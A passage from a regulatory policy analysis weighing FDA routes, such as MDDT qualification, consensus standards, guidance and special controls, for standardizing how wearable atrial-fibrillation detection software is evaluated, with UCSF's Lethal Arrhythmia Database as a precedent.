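Qualification lets ablation researchers rely on AFib History's weekly estimate, but it did not make Apple's validation method a standard. A competitor developing a burden feature does not have to copy Apple's study design or its 15-point limit. The tool is also for evaluating ablation devices, whereas Ding and colleagues want a method for evaluating the monitoring software itself.

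The Lethal Arrhythmia Database (LAD) is a closer precedent. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) built it from 19 months of recordings of 5,319 intensive care patients, and the FDA qualified it in March 2024. It tests whether software can detect three life-threatening rhythms, none of which is AF. According to UCSF's *LAD FAQ*, a company submits its software, and UCSF staff run it on all the recordings and return a report. The company never gets the test recordings or their labels.

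UCSF fixed the scoring rules in advance, so software from different companies is tested the same way. A detection counts as correct if it starts within five seconds of a labeled event. The report gives event-level sensitivity and positive predictive value for the whole database and for subgroups defined by characteristics such as age and sex.

The labels miss some episodes because people reviewed only what existing algorithms had found in the recordings. From a random sample, UCSF estimated that fewer than 400 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, were missing, in addition to the 6,568 it had labeled. If a new program detected 6,000 of the labeled episodes and 300 of the missing ones, with no false detections, the 300 would count as false positives. Its reported PPV would be 95.2% instead of 100% because it found episodes the older algorithms had missed.

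The FDA also says that a good report may not be enough for clearance, and that a company may need more data if its software monitors ambulatory patients or uses AI. Many products that look for AF do both.

The database probably took more than a year to qualify. The FDA's summary gives a submission date of October 3, 2023, 177 days before qualification, but the submission number begins with 22, which probably means that the proposal arrived in 2022. AFib History took 132 days from the date in its summary, and its number begins with 23.

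### Guidance, special controls and a single company's file

The FDA can recommend a published method in its own guidance without waiting for a standards body, but issuing guidance can be slow. The agency took two years to finalize its guidance on recognizing standards and more than four years for its guidance on using them. Federal law also directs agencies to use consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless using them would be unlawful or impractical.

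A special control is the only one of the five routes that would make the guideline's measures compulsory. The FDA could amend the regulation for pulse software, but existing products meet the current controls and many make no claim that would need the extra tests. A De Novo request from a company that wants to claim continuous monitoring is more promising. If the FDA decided this was a new intended use, it could create a separate device type and require, for example, results during movement and the share of the day with a usable signal. It has written detailed test requirements this way before, including the rule that AI software for heart conditions must be tested at three or more sites.

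A single company could use the guideline now by proposing onset errors, time to detection and an artifact curve in a Pre-Submission and asking the FDA whether they would support its claim. The answer would apply only to that company's product. But if the FDA cleared the product and the company published the results, a competitor that chose that product as its predicate would have a reason to report the same measures.

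### What the guideline would need

| Route | What someone would have to add |
|---|---|
| Consensus standard | A standards body, one definition of each measure, a reference ECG, and rules for missed episodes and unreadable signals |
| MDDT | A fixed scoring procedure or a collection of test recordings, with evidence that it gives accurate and repeatable results |
| FDA guidance | Recommendations specific enough for a reviewer to check, and a decision by the FDA to write them |
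| Special control | A short requirement that every product of the type could meet, tied to a risk to health |
| One company's use | The company's own definitions and performance goals, fixed before the study |

The FDA can recognize a standard that sets no pass marks, as it has with EC57. A developer seeking MDDT qualification does need criteria for the tool, such as how closely two laboratories must agree when they score the same recordings. These criteria are separate from a minimum sensitivity for the AF software being tested.

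A written method can qualify as a Medical Device Development Tool (MDDT) without any test recordings. In October 2020, for example, the FDA qualified a rubric for using a general scoring system to rate security flaws in medical devices. The Ding guideline is much less settled than that rubric. Its Artifact Tolerance Index has three versions that can rank the same two products differently, so two evaluators could follow the guideline correctly and disagree. Before the guideline could qualify, someone would have to choose one version, specify the signal-quality software and publish a program that does the calculation.

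Test recordings would be harder to supply. Ding and colleagues note that the data from the large Apple, Fitbit and Huawei studies are not available to other researchers. Even if they were, software tuned to one watch's light sensor might do badly on recordings from another, because pulse signals depend on the sensor. That result would not show how well the software works on its own hardware. A shared collection could store beat-to-beat intervals instead of raw signals, but it could not then be used to test a neural network that analyzes the shape of the pulse wave, or any product's ability to reject a bad signal.

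The easiest route is for one company to use the guideline, because that requires no decision about other products. Among the routes that would help several companies, a qualified scoring procedure is probably the easiest. The FDA gives weight to tools for areas without consensus standards or established methods, and the developer would not need to persuade a committee. The agency suggests seeking recognition as a standard when a method is mature and widely accepted. The guideline is not yet either, but it could become both after a few years of use as a tool.

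### The case for and against a common standard

The main argument for a standard is that it would let buyers compare products, which they cannot do using the PPVs that Apple and Fitbit have published. AAMI's *Testing and reporting performance results of cardiac rhythm and ST segment measurement* (2012) points out that shared recordings made such comparisons possible for ECG software. Ding and colleagues expect a standard to help researchers, and users choosing a product, in the same way.

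A standard would also save work. Before the MDDT program, each FDA review team had to judge a tool again whenever a company used it. The FDA says proper use of standards typically reduces the documents a company must provide and may shorten the review, but it does not say by how much. A company making pulse software would still need its own clinical results to meet the special controls.

A drawback of a fixed test is that companies can tune their software to it. UCSF hides the recordings, which prevents companies from training on them directly but does not entirely prevent tuning. The full report gives results for each recording, so a company that bought a report on every new version could keep the changes that raised its score. Limiting the number of reports or regularly replacing some of the recordings would reduce the problem.

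A recognized standard can also keep an old test method in use after better ones exist. Companies may use a better test, but they have to justify it, so the old test keeps an advantage even though it is voluntary. The FDA's summary for the UCSF database attributes part of the stagnation in hospital alarm software to the old ECG standards, and reports that as many as 90% of critical alarms can be false. The summary argues for a replacement, so it is not neutral evidence, and other causes are plausible. Still, a pulse standard written in 2018 might well have scored single tachograms, Apple's main measure at the time, and within four years companies were reporting results by person, by 15-minute interval and by weekly burden.

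The effect on small companies depends on what the standard requires. Apple and Fitbit could recruit study participants from their own users, which a startup cannot do. A shared test could narrow that gap if it were cheap enough. UCSF's price depends on the type of report and customer, and it gives quotes only on request. The FDA has grants that may support small businesses developing standards and tools, but these would not pay for each company's tests. If the standard instead required every company to run its own study during exercise, sleep and sitting, with enough people in each demographic group, the largest companies could comply most easily.

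A standard limited to reporting would cost much less. It could require every company to publish how many people enrolled, how many had AF, what share of readings the software discarded and how long an episode had to last to count. Companies already have these numbers, and reporting them would not give companies a reason to tune the software to a particular set of recordings. Buyers would still compare results from different groups of people, but they could see how the groups differed.
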